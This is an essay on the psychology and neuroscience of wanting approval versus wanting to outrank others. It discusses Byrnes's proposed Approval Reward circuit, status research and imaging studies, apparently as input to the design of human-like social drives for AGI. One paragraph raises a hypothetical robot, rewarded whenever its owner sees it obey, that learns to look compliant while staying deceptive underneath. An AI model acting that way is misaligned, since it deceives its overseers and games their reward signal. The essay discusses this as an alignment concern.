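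The tendency to compare also seems to depend on the situation. In a third experiment, with 256 people, Luffarelli and colleagues asked some participants to compare themselves with a stranger in a photograph and others just to describe the stranger. They then showed everyone the result of a student who had scored one point above the class average. Participants who had only described the stranger rated the student as more satisfied when scores were high. Those who had compared themselves with the stranger did not, and if anything leaned slightly the other way. If a brief exercise can change these ratings, the weight b may not be fixed for each person, and an office that posts a league table every month may be raising it in its staff.

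A person who cared only about their lead over the average, though, should not mind if everyone's score rises by the same amount, because the lead stays the same. Frequent comparers apparently did mind. Luffarelli and colleagues think that such people judge their competence largely by the others' average, so a high average makes them feel less able even when their own score has risen just as much. If so, they minded because they misjudged how well they were doing, not because they preferred to be ahead.

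The scores measured performance, not approval, and the participants were mostly guessing how someone else would feel. The effect was also small compared with that of being above or below average.

### Being liked and being admired

Approval can mean being liked or being looked up to, and wanting one might be different from wanting the other. Mark Leary's sociometer theory treats self-esteem as a gauge of how far other people accept us. Just as hunger alerts us to a lack of food, low self-esteem alerts us to the danger of exclusion, which could be fatal for our ancestors. In *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) add hierometer theory, which holds that how we feel about ourselves also tracks our status, and so helps us judge when to compete for a higher place and when to back off.

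Mahadevan and colleagues define inclusion as being liked and accepted, and status as being respected and admired. People can have one without the other. For example, we may respect an accomplished rival we dislike, or like a buffoon nobody respects. Earlier studies often mixed the two. Leary's team, for instance, studied acceptance using a list of events that included dropping out of college and getting into an honour society, which both have at least as much to do with status as with acceptance.

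In a survey of 940 people from more than 60 countries, Mahadevan and colleagues found that self-esteem correlated with both status (.30) and inclusion (.31), each after controlling for the other. Narcissism, by which they mean an inflated and entitled view of oneself within the normal range, rose with status (.31) but was unrelated to inclusion (.01). In a second survey, of 627 Americans, people who felt more included were less narcissistic than others with the same status.

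They then ran two experiments to see whether feedback about status and inclusion causes these feelings. Students took a long computer test that supposedly predicted how much other people would respect and like them over their lives. The computer then put each student at about the 90th or the 35th percentile for status, and separately for inclusion. In both experiments, high scores for either raised self-esteem. High status scores also made students more narcissistic. High inclusion scores had no clear effect on narcissism in the smaller experiment, with 104 students, and reduced it in the larger one, with 259.

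This matters for the wish to outrank others because narcissism involves feeling superior. One statement in the smaller experiment's questionnaire was "I am more capable than other people". Admiration seems to encourage that feeling but affection does not, even though the students learned about the affection through a ranking, which placed them as more likeable than about 90 per cent of young adults.

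The experiments also used percentiles, which limits what they can show. A student told she is at the 91st percentile for inclusion learns both that people will like her and that they will like her more than most. Her self-esteem may have risen for either reason. Mahadevan and colleagues show that people respond differently to affection and to admiration, but they don't show that either response is free of comparison. The results also don't show that the brain has two separate mechanisms, since one mechanism could respond differently to two kinds of news.

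Some items in the first survey did not fit on either side. Responses to statements such as "approve of my behavior" and "think well of how I conduct myself" formed a separate group, so Mahadevan and colleagues dropped those statements. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in Byrnes's proposal, because the dropped statements were the ones about conduct, and he hopes that a wish for approval will lead a machine to take pride in honest and helpful conduct.

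Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) found in *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* that respect and admiration predicted self-esteem better than income, education and occupation did. This is evidence against the idea that people value admiration only for the money and position that come with it, although respect from the people around us may bring other benefits, such as help and invitations, that those measures miss.

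The difference between affection and standing is familiar from school. Developmental psychologists have often described popular children as likeable and helpful, and being likeable is close to having approval. But pupils also use "popular" for classmates who are prominent and influential, including some whom few people like. Popularity in this second sense is close to rank because it distinguishes some pupils from the rest, so a pupil who likes everybody in her class can still hardly say that everybody is popular.

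Researchers who ask pupils which classmates they like and which are popular learn what a class thinks of a child, but not what the child wants. A girl who longs to be popular may want to rank above her classmates, or she may want the party invitations that popular girls get. Researchers could ask her whether she would still want to be popular if everyone got invited.

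## How an approval drive could work in the brain

Surveys and experiments can show that people want approval, but not how the brain produces that wish. A designer who hopes to copy it needs at least an outline of the mechanism. The most detailed proposal is a circuit that Byrnes (2024) describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and develops in *Social drives 2*. The circuit turns another person's apparent pleasure into a reward and contains no step that compares people.

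Any such circuit has to get around the symbol grounding problem, because the hardwired part of the brain can use only simple signals, such as a face in view or a feeling of pleasure. Suppose Ben hands his manager a report, and she reads the first page, looks up at him and smiles. Byrnes's circuit operates in the fraction of a second after that smile.

### Noticing the manager

Byrnes thinks the brainstem has innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking, much as it has one for scuttling spiders. They respond to simple patterns and make mistakes. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). It also draws Ben's eyes and attention to the manager, so he stops thinking about lunch and thinks about her.

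Ben's flag can also switch on when his manager is absent, if he just thinks about her. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small learning circuits mostly in areas such as the amygdala. Each one learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before a particular hardwired reaction, and its output can then trigger that reaction. This is also why people get jittery when they hear there is a spider behind them.

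### Reading her feeling

The cortex also has a model of the body's state, including pain, pleasure and arousal (bodily alertness). Signals from the body normally keep this model in line with what the person is actually feeling. Byrnes proposes that the flag briefly turns attention away from those signals. The model then settles into whatever state best fits the rest of Ben's thoughts. He is looking at his smiling manager and associates smiles with pleasure, so the pattern for pleasure becomes active.

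Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he says the name may be too grand. It lasts a fraction of a second and requires only a learned association between how Ben's manager looks and a feeling. Ben doesn't have to imagine being her.

The hardwired part of the brain still can't identify which feeling the pattern stands for without another short-term predictor. This predictor learns from Ben's own experience which pattern in the body model goes with actual pleasure, and it gives the same output when that pattern appears while he is looking at his manager. The circuit then attributes the pleasure to her if the flag is on and to Ben if it is off.

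This predictor has to stop learning while the flag is on. The manager's smile activates the pattern for pleasure, but Ben may not be feeling any, so a predictor that kept learning would register an error. After enough such errors, it would stop responding to other people's feelings.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, doubts that the brain needs special machinery for this. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards would naturally generalise from its own pain to pain in others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. A boy who sees his friend stub a toe will soon notice that his own toe doesn't hurt. If Millidge is right, though,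 there may be no innate circuit here for a designer to copy or edit.

Ben's brain also has to distinguish his feelings about his manager from her own feelings. Byrnes gives the example of a tyrannical boss who makes every conversation stressful. One predictor works from what the employee sees, and it learns to raise his arousal whenever she approaches. The predictor that works from the body model is unaffected by this history and responds only if the boss herself seems stressed.

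### From her pleasure to his reward

Two more signals decide what the manager's pleasure is worth to Ben. One is the friend–enemy parameter, an internal setting for each person that decides whether their pleasure feels good or bad to us. The other is the burst of arousal Ben feels on noticing her, which tracks how much is at stake for him in dealing with her. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simplified version fits in one line:

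reward = f · s · p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. The arousal s is never negative, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If the manager's smile gives a p of 0.5, Ben counts her as a friend (f = 1) and his arousal is 2, his reward is 1. The same smile from a neighbour he likes just as much, but who has no power over his life, might produce an arousal of only 0.4, and so a reward of 0.2. If Ben hated his manager (f = −1), her smile would give him a reward of −1, and he would rather see her frown.

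Byrnes used to think we want a person's approval in proportion to how much we like or admire them. He now thinks the stakes matter more, since people react strongly to a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but cared little about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. Some triggers of arousal may be innate, such as the other person's height, and others are learned, such as their power over one's career. So the circuit makes Ben want some people's approval more than others', but it does not measure his own rank.

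The formula leaves out some possible effects. Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. If so, a switch from friend to enemy could change more than the sign in the formula. He also thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

The formula has no term for Ana, so if the manager praises her as well, Ben's reward for his own praise should stay the same. He might get a little extra reward from seeing two people he likes happy. If he minds, either the praise for Ana has changed one of the three quantities or something outside this circuit is responsible. Ben may now think the manager is less impressed with him than he had believed, which lowers p. Or he may have begun to see Ana as an enemy, so that seeing her pleased is now unpleasant for him.

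Byrnes has not worked out what sets the friend–enemy parameter. He suggests that it moves towards "friend" for people who bring us good things, and that many other innate circuits probably affect it too. This gap is serious because if being outdone were enough to turn a friend into an enemy, a form of rivalry would be built into the circuit after all.

### Four rewards

As described so far, the circuit would reward Ben when his manager is pleased about anything, such as a good sandwich. Byrnes's explanation for why people want approval in particular is that the innate detectors fire most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. Ben therefore gets his largest rewards when his manager is pleased while thinking about him, so he learns to want that.

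*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about us.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good feelings about you feel good and their bad feelings about you feel bad |
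| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation Reward: upsetting them feels good, so you want to pick fights |

If Ben likes his manager, he gets Sympathy Reward when she smiles at a message from her daughter and Approval Reward when she smiles at him because of his report. If he hates her, he gets Schadenfreude Reward when she spills coffee on her laptop and Provocation Reward when his remark makes her furious. The table omits the drive to feel feared because Byrnes attributes it to a separate circuit that responds to signs of fear or submission.

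In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells produce the drives we feel toward friends and those we feel toward enemies. Sympathy and Approval Reward, however, come from the same cells in different situations. If so, designers should find it easier to leave out spite than to include the wish for approval without sympathy.

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, that suggests compassionate people should also want approval most. Byrnes's impression is that the two traits vary fairly independently, which he attributes to differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, gets most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, so she will grow up caring more about approval than about other people's happiness. Byrnes infers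 that thrill-seekers and extraverts, who in his view have low arousal, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because it lets the circuit produce almost any correlation between the two traits.

### Nobody has found the neurons

Neuroscientists have not identified the groups of cells this proposal depends on. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus and the friend–enemy cells are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He would look for the predictor that reads other people's feelings in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. He is sure about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the brief simulation. He calls the circuit that turns this simulation into reward much more speculative and "oversimplified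 at best".

Byrnes suggests that researchers could search for the flag by locating one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing where its outputs go, and studying those targets one at a time. Until someone does this, the main support for the circuit is that it fits everyday experience and what neuroscientists know about the brain's general layout. This support is limited because he designed the circuit to fit both. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but notes that evolution could equally well have produced more than one.

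### Imagined approval and pride

On the train home, Ben remembers the smile and feels good again. People can get a reward from a thought alone, as when someone realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment. Most AI systems that learn from reward can't, because their reward depends on events and not on their thoughts.

Byrnes uses the spider example to explain why brains work this way. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person would learn to close his eyes instead of leaving the room. The brain avoids this mistake because its short-term predictors feed into the reward circuit, so the belief that a spider is near also feels bad. The same arrangement makes an imagined smile from the manager rewarding, though less so than a real one.

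Imagining approval is quick and effortless, and Byrnes thinks nearly everyone is addicted to it. He would not be surprised if a typical person thought about how they might look to others 10,000 times a day, getting a tiny reward each time, though that number is a guess. He noticed the habit in himself when he wondered why he rereads his own blog posts after someone important to him has praised them. He concluded that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph. Byrnes says we sometimes call this imagined approval pride.

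Pride can affect what people do when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices the robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, but to be deceptive and ruthless underneath. Ben's colleagues can't read his mind, just as the owner can't read the robot's, but Ben's own reward circuit responds to his thoughts. When he considers padding his expenses, he may picture a colleague's disgust and feel ashamed before he claims any money.

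Byrnes also uses imagined approval to explain self-image. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, he will probably say he loves walking but is addicted to his book. Among people who admire readers, he would say he loves reading but is too restless to sit still. When he thinks of himself doing either, he partly sees himself from outside, so the thought feels good if his friends would approve. Byrnes argues that people treat the wishes that feel good in this kind of thought as their own and call the others urges. They use willpower to pursue the first kind and resist the second.

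If this is right, Approval Reward affects what people want to want, as well as what they do around others. This is a large part of why Byrnes finds it appealing as a model for AGI.

### Credit, norms and punishment

When Ben solves a problem for his manager, she is pleased and thinks of him, so he learns to help. But the circuit responds to how pleased she seems, whether or not he has earned her approval, so he can get the same reward by taking credit for Ana's work or keeping quiet about a mistake. Byrnes lists flattery, sugar-coating and competing for credit among the effects of Approval Reward, alongside the sincere wish to help.

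Criticism gives Ben a reason to do better, but the formula shows other ways to stop it from hurting. He can avoid his manager so that he never sees her frown, lower s by deciding that her opinion doesn't matter, or turn f negative by starting to see her as an enemy. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, often without noticing.

People also follow norms because people they admire approve of those norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, whose opinions seem unimportant to them. Byrnes thinks most rebels are also following norms, but those of another group or of a character in a film.

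He gives a similar account of why people punish those who break norms. If Ben's friends value honesty, they will associate him with honesty when they see him criticise a liar. One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that this works only if people already know that those who punish lying tend to value honesty. If nobody had ever punished a liar, nobody would expect approval for doing so, so nobody would start. The reader concluded that Approval Reward could keep the custom going but that some other motive must have started it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they also mock each other for harmless things such as clothes.

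Byrnes accepted the point and answered with a two-step model. First, people come into conflict for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, two sisters have to share one takeaway, but one wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Each is making the other's evening worse, so each shifts a little towards "enemy" in the other's brain, and they get angry. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

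In the second step, people use that pattern. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty. If Carol gets angry with a liar, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol enjoys the approval she expects. The same applies to anything else Doris likes, such as baggy jeans.

The reader found this plausible if Byrnes can explain how the friend–enemy parameter changes. The answer also means that Approval Reward by itself did not produce norm enforcement, because the first step requires people to be able to see someone as an enemy. A machine that could never see anyone that way might still learn to punish for approval, since it would grow up among humans who already do so.

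### Prestige without a drive for prestige

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also explains why people seek prestige. If most of the people Ben meets are glad to see him and think well of him, he gets the reward again and again. So he wants to be liked and admired in general, and the brain does not need a separate drive for prestige.

Byrnes also doubts that the genome could build a drive for status. Prestige might mean a seat at the right table in a school canteen, a film career or a high score on an internet forum. The genome cannot specify all of these in advance, and because of the symbol grounding problem it cannot attach a reward to a learned concept of status either. But it can build a circuit that responds to pleasure in other people, because the hardwired part of the brain already has a signal for pleasure.

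One objection is that people pursue prestige in very different settings and make plans for it that take years, which seems to require at least an intuitive concept of prestige to aim at. Byrnes replies with the example of a boy who wants to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dreams of film stardom at dinner. The boy can plan for each, but nothing in his brain needs to connect the two. Both futures attract him because he imagines people in them who are pleased with him.

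People could therefore seek prestige without a concept of it, but many adults clearly have the concept. Thinking about prestige can then become rewarding, and they may come to want it for its own sake. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes holds that a learned desire lasts only as long as it predicts reward. On that view, a person's wish for prestige should fade once their prestige stops bringing approval.

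According to a rival theory, prestige is people's real goal and everything else is a means to it. Byrnes associates this theory with Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson (*The Elephant in the Brain*, 2018), among others. Its proponents say that people who do not feel they are chasing prestige are deceiving themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Folly of Fools* (2011) that evolution favoured self-deception because it helps us deceive others. Byrnes considers a specific instinct for self-deception implausible as neuroscience, and thinks imagined approval is enough to explain why people's self-images flatter them.

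He agrees that prestige is sometimes a very important motive, but he thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe. For example, on the prestige theory, you enjoy bringing someone good news because they will think a little more highly of you in future. He thinks you enjoy it because they are happy with you now, and that any gain in prestige is incidental. He calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict more or less the same behaviour.

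The predictions should differ when approval can't last. For example, a woman with good news might visit her grandmother, who forgets every conversation within minutes. She would much rather tell the news herself than let a nurse do it. The visit will not raise her standing with her grandmother, and sympathy alone would not make her care who delivers the news. Approval Reward easily explains her preference, because her grandmother will smile at her. A defender of the prestige theory could reply that the woman's instincts are misfiring in an unusual situation, or that she wants the nurse to think well of her.

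If Byrnes is right that the brain has no drive for prestige, a designer has no such drive to remove. But the prestige that Approval Reward leads people to seek need not involve rank, because the circuit responds only to whether someone is pleased with us, not to why. If Ben and Ana's manager smiles at any good work, both can get the reward, but if she smiles only at the best report of the week, Ben has to beat Ana to get it, even though no part of the circuit compares him with her.

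## Four possible sources of the wish to outrank

If Ben wants only the manager's approval, he would be just as happy if Ana had it too, even when he has to beat her to get it, but he would not be if he wants to outrank her. The wish to outrank her could have at least four sources. Ben may enjoy making people afraid of him, or he may dislike Ana. His brain may value whatever he gets relative to what other people get. Or he may have learned that people with high standing usually get their way. More than one of these could apply, and a designer would have to deal with each differently.

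### The drive to feel feared

The drive to feel feared that Byrnes describes would use some of the same machinery as the approval circuit. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sketches one version, in which a parallel circuit rewards Ben when the person he is looking at seems to feel fear or submission. The size of the reward again depends on Ben's own arousal. As with approval, eye contact makes the reward larger, so Ben learns to want people to be afraid of him in particular.

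Byrnes also calls this a "drive to receive submission". A rat submits, for example, when it rolls onto its back in front of a threatening rival. Byrnes isn't sure which name is better, because he suspects that one brain signal leads to both submitting and running away. The drive has an evolutionary benefit, since an animal whose rivals submit gets first choice of food and mates without a fight.

The loser can benefit too. *Dominance in humans*, by Zeng and colleagues, describes models in which two animals want the same thing and each can fight or give way. If the animals settle who gives way by some difference between them, even an arbitrary one such as who arrived first, they avoid damaging fights.

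An animal can do this without knowing its rank, because it only has to recognise whether a given opponent will yield. Byrnes's circuit likewise responds to one person's fear, not to the number of people below Ben. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes repeats a claim from Reddit that three hens often form a loop, like rock-paper-scissors, in which each dominates the next. No hen in the loop ranks first, but each has another that submits to it.

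If this drive caused Ben's wish to outrank Ana, he would want to see her flinch. Beating her in an anonymous ranking would not satisfy him, and he would have no reason to mind the manager praising her. So the drive explains the meeting poorly, though it fits the surgeon who wrecks the careers of people who cross him. A designer could leave out the step that turns other people's fear into reward and keep the machinery for reading feelings, which the approval circuit also needs.

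One remaining problem with Byrnes's sketch is that the circuit might reward Ben for watching a friend submit to a bully who is threatening them both. Byrnes suggests that the circuit could switch off whenever Ben himself is afraid.

There is also little evidence that people want to be feared for its own sake. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) describes a study of student project teams in which dominant members had a lot of influence at first but had lost their advantage by the fourth week, while prestigious members gained influence over the four months. The dominant students kept their reputation for dominance, which might mean that they went on intimidating people after it had stopped working, as someone with an innate drive would. But a reputation can outlast the behaviour that produced it, or the students may have been slow to notice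 that they had lost influence.

### Hostility towards a rival

Ben may want Ana to fail because he sees her as an enemy, in which case her displeasure is rewarding in itself. This reward depends on how Ana feels, not on how Ben is doing. He would therefore accept a loss to harm her even if she were already far below him, which someone who cared only about rank would never do. He would not mind being behind Chloe, whom he likes, and he would get little satisfaction from outranking Ana if she were content with her place.

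Sports fans seem to feel this way about rival teams. Cikara and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of Red Sox and Yankees fans while they watched baseball plays. When the rival team failed, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, even if the rival was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response also said they were more likely to be aggressive towards a rival fan. The response to a rival's failure against a third team may not be pure hostility, because the Red Sox and the Yankees compete in the same division, so a defeat for one can improve the other's position in the standings.

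Hostility also needs a cause. In Byrnes's example of the two sisters, from the comments on *Social drives 2*, it starts when one person makes another's life worse. But a compliment to Ana makes Ben's life worse only if he loses something by it, such as a promotion, or if he already minds her doing well. So hostility could turn a conflict over a promotion into a wish to see Ana humiliated, but it can't explain why Ben would mind the compliment when he loses nothing by it.

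It may also be hard to detect. Byrnes doubts that we can see someone as a friend and an enemy at the same moment. He thinks which one we see depends on what we're paying attention to about them, and that we can switch very quickly. Ben could be fond of Ana over lunch and resent her as soon as someone mentions the promotion. If a researcher asked him at lunch whether he liked her, he could honestly say yes.

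To remove this source, a designer would have to keep the friend–enemy parameter from going below zero, so that nobody's displeasure could become rewarding. That would not affect a wish to outrank friends.

### Other people as a reference point

A bonus of £500 is pleasant if everyone else got £200 and disappointing if they got £1,000. The brain may judge approval the same way, using what others receive as a reference point and treating anything less as a loss. The inputs would be Ben's result and those of the people he compares himself with, and the output would be a good or bad feeling that depends on the difference.

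Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the classic theory of such comparisons, proposes that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. A runner who finishes a race in 40 minutes doesn't know whether that is good until she hears other people's times. Comparisons with similar people are the most informative, and Noba's *Social Comparison* gives the example of professional athletes, who compare themselves with other professionals far more than with amateurs. This drive differs from a wish to outrank others, because learning that she came last would satisfy it as well as learning that she came first.

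Festinger added a second drive that applies only to abilities, "a unidirectional drive upward", which makes people want to keep improving. The encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes* explains that this drive leads people to compare themselves with others who are slightly better, and makes members of a group compete. It attributes the drive to the value a culture places on improvement. If that is right, this drive may be learned, and a machine could have the drive to evaluate itself without wanting to win.

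In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, whether another person's success hurts depends on how well they do, how close they are to us, and how much the activity matters to our view of ourselves. If Ana wins a chess tournament, Ben can enjoy being the champion's friend because he doesn't play chess. But if he prides himself on his reports and hers are better, her success hurts, especially because they are close. He can protect his self-image by improving, by seeing less of her, by deciding that reports don't matter, or by holding her back.

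Tesser and Smith tested the last of these in 1980 with a word-guessing game in which participants gave clues to friends and strangers. Participants tended to give friends easier clues than strangers when they believed the game measured nothing important, but harder clues when they believed it measured important abilities. Hostility is an unlikely explanation, since people presumably like their friends more than strangers. Fear is also unlikely, because a hard clue doesn't frighten anyone.

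A simple formula shows how a reference point can produce rivalry:

value = r_i − [(1 − w)·e_i + w·R_i]

Here r_i is the approval that Ben receives, e_i is the amount he is used to, and R_i is the average that others receive. The weight w is how much the others count in his reference point. The formula can also be written as

value = (1 − w)·(r_i − e_i) + w·(r_i − R_i)

The second part is the comparison term from the utility function, with w in place of b. If Ben receives 6, is used to 5, the others average 6, and w is 0.5, the value to him is 0.5. If the others' average drops to 5, the value doubles to 1, although nobody thinks any better of him.

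If w is 0, Ben compares himself only with his own past. Byrnes suggested something like this in *Valence series 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, a post he has since largely disowned. People used to a lot of admiration might stop enjoying it unless they got more than usual. That could make Ben insatiable, but it would give him no reason to resent Ana's compliment.

Even with a positive w, the comparison affects what Ben does only when he can influence the others' results. Suppose he is choosing between two ways of writing a report, and neither affects Ana's result. Subtracting her result lowers the value of both options equally, so he chooses as he would without the comparison, though he feels worse in the weeks when she does well. But if he can withhold data she needs, the comparison makes withholding it more attractive, because her worse result lowers his reference point.

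A designer would therefore have to keep other people's results out of the reference point, or at least any that the machine could influence. Disappointment alone would not show that the designer had failed. If the manager praises Ana first, a machine in Ben's place may forecast praise for itself and then be less surprised when it comes. As long as the forecast affects only how the machine learns and not the reward, the machine gains nothing by spoiling Ana's work.

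### Learning that it pays to lead

Byrnes says that when two people want different things, the one whose wishes count for more is "leading". In *Social status part 2/2*, he points out that leading helps with every other desire. A hungry person who leads can choose the restaurant, and a curious one can choose the topic of conversation. So anyone who wants anything has a reason to want to lead, and people can learn to want high standing from experience of what it brings, without any innate interest in rank. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* likewise holds that the privileges of high rank motivate people to establish dominance over others.

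If people want to lead only because it is useful, they should be glad to follow when following is more useful. In one of Byrnes's examples, a tourist in a dangerous country wants her guide to decide where they go, because a pretty river may be full of piranhas. In another, a nervous worker helping to carry an expensive machine through a narrow doorway is relieved when his colleague takes charge, partly because she will get the blame if they drop it.

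People may also fight about leading without caring who leads more. In another of Byrnes's examples, a mother gingerly asks her 30-year-old daughter to break up with her girlfriend, and the daughter snaps at her. The mother wanted perhaps 10 per cent of the say and the daughter thought she was entitled to all of it, but neither was trying to overtake the other. Byrnes doubts that half the say is a special threshold for humans, so some apparent struggles over rank may be about how much say each person gets.

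People could also have an innate drive to lead. Byrnes compares this with staying away from cliffs, which people do both because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights. Sometimes only one of these mechanisms operates. People have no innate fear of guns but learn not to play with loaded ones, and they avoid large spiders even when they know the spiders are harmless.

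Byrnes strongly believes that innate drives contribute to the wish to lead, but he doesn't think there is an innate drive to lead as such. Evolutionary psychologists often propose innate drives to be a leader or to imitate successful people. Byrnes considers these implausible because of the symbol grounding problem, which is also his objection to a built-in drive for status. People who are liked or feared tend to get their way, so the drives to be liked and to be feared, together with the usefulness of leading, could produce the same behaviour.

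This argument works against a drive that needs the concept of a leader, but less well against a cruder one that responds when another person gives way, because Byrnes himself proposes a circuit that responds to submission. If that circuit also responded when someone gave way willingly and without fear, it would be very close to an innate drive to lead.

In 2025, Byrnes added a more general rule about learned desires to the valence post. He thinks people want something either because it has regularly come a second or so before an innate reward, or because they are consciously thinking of what it will get them, as when someone goes upstairs for a sweater. He used the rule to argue that wanting to be liked must have an innate root. If the rule also holds for rank, a promotion that is months away can't by itself make Ben enjoy beating Ana. Either he has the promotion in mind, or beating her brings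 him something right away, such as an admiring look.

The rule depends on Byrnes's view of how the brain assigns credit for rewards. In reinforcement learning, a critic can learn to value an early step because it leads to a later one with a high predicted reward, and such chains can be long. Ben's brain might learn in this way to value being ahead, even when he isn't thinking about promotion.

A designer who wanted to prevent this kind of rank-seeking would have to make high standing less useful, as some human societies do, because the reward function has no term for rank to remove. Cheng reports that in many forager societies successful hunters have no right to distribute the meat and their families get no larger share. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, respected elected leaders don't take a larger share either. But prestigious Tsimane men have longer reproductive careers, and fewer of their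 children die. Since prestige still brings these advantages, the fact that people in such societies gain it doesn't show that they want it for its own sake.

### The case for a fundamental status motive

Many psychologists think that people want status for its own sake. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) review the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* and agree. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give to someone who seems useful to them, which amounts to prestige. In their view, a fundamental motive must affect long-term well-being and health, lead to a wide range of behaviour, be an end in itself, and appear in people of different cultures, ages and personalities.

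Substantial evidence links status to well-being. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of .45. When business students moved into their first jobs, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of other needs did.

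This is good evidence that people want respect, but much of it doesn't show that they want more respect than others have. For example, the international survey asked people whether they felt others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and everyone in a country could say yes to both.

Some of the evidence does involve comparison. In England, people with higher incomes than their neighbours were more satisfied with their lives, and unemployment hurts more when most people nearby have jobs. Anderson and colleagues interpret these as effects of status. They could equally arise because people use their neighbours as a reference point, since my neighbour's new kitchen can make mine look shabby even if he thinks no less of me.

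It is also unclear whether people want status as an end in itself. Some psychologists, including Mark Leary, suspect that people seek it to be accepted. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked for studies that controlled for how accepted people felt, and found that status still predicted well-being. They did not do the same for the practical benefits of status, although by their own account people with high status get their suggestions followed, escape some obligations and have privileged access to scarce resources. Someone who wanted only these benefits would also be happier with high status.

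The universality of the wish is also weak evidence that it has its own reward in the brain. Byrnes points out that people everywhere may adopt the same habit because they all learn the same lesson from experience, which he calls "convergent learning". Anderson and colleagues similarly accept that present-day social conditions would probably make people want status even if evolution had not. A motive could therefore pass most of their tests without such a reward.

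Their review excludes dominance, and they say that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. The review therefore provides no evidence for or against the drive to feel feared that Byrnes proposes.

### Removing one cause at a time

Researchers could try to tell the four sources apart by taking away what each one depends on. They could study Ben where nobody shows fear or submission, or where he likes everyone he competes with. They could hide other people's results from him, or make sure high rank brings no money, influence or other benefit. The table shows whether his wish to outrank others should survive each change if it has only one source. If the wish survives all four changes, it probably has more than one source, or one that isn't in the table. They would also have to watch him for some time, because a learned desire can take a while to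 fade.

| Source of the wish | Nobody shows fear or submission | Ben has no enemies | Ben can't see others' results | Rank brings no practical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to feel feared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostility | Yes | No | Partly, since he can still enjoy upsetting an enemy in person | Yes |
| Others as a reference point | Yes | Yes | No, unless he guesses their results | Yes |
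| Learning that it pays to lead | Yes, if he can get his way without frightening people | Yes | Yes | No, but it may fade slowly |

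## What human brain imaging shows about approval and comparison

If the wish for approval and the wish to outrank others used different parts of the brain, scans could help tell them apart. Researchers have scanned people while they received praise, found out what others had earned, or faced a rise or fall in a ranking. Much the same reward regions responded in all three cases, which is hard to interpret.

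Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have recently become more active. Each reading covers a small cube of brain, often about 3 mm wide, that contains a huge number of neurons. Two separate groups of neurons with different jobs can therefore look like one group that does both if they lie in the same cubes. Each region also does many things, so activity there doesn't show which of them a person's brain is doing.

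### Praise and money

In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people as they won money and as they learned that others had a good opinion of them. Both rewards increased activity in overlapping areas of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards. NIPS (2008), the Japanese research institute that announced the result, took it as strong evidence that the striatum processes a good reputation in the same way as money.

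This is what one would expect if approval is rewarding, as Byrnes proposes, but it doesn't show that the wish for approval is innate. The striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value, so it could respond to approval because people have learned what approval brings.

The overlap could also come from two intermixed groups of neurons, one responding to praise and the other to money. Wake and Izuma, in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, re-analysed the 2008 data to test this. They looked at the pattern of activity within a region, meaning which cubes were more active and which were less, instead of averaging over the whole region. If praise and money use the same neurons, they should produce similar patterns. They found evidence of similar patterns in parts of the striatum, including the left caudate nucleus.

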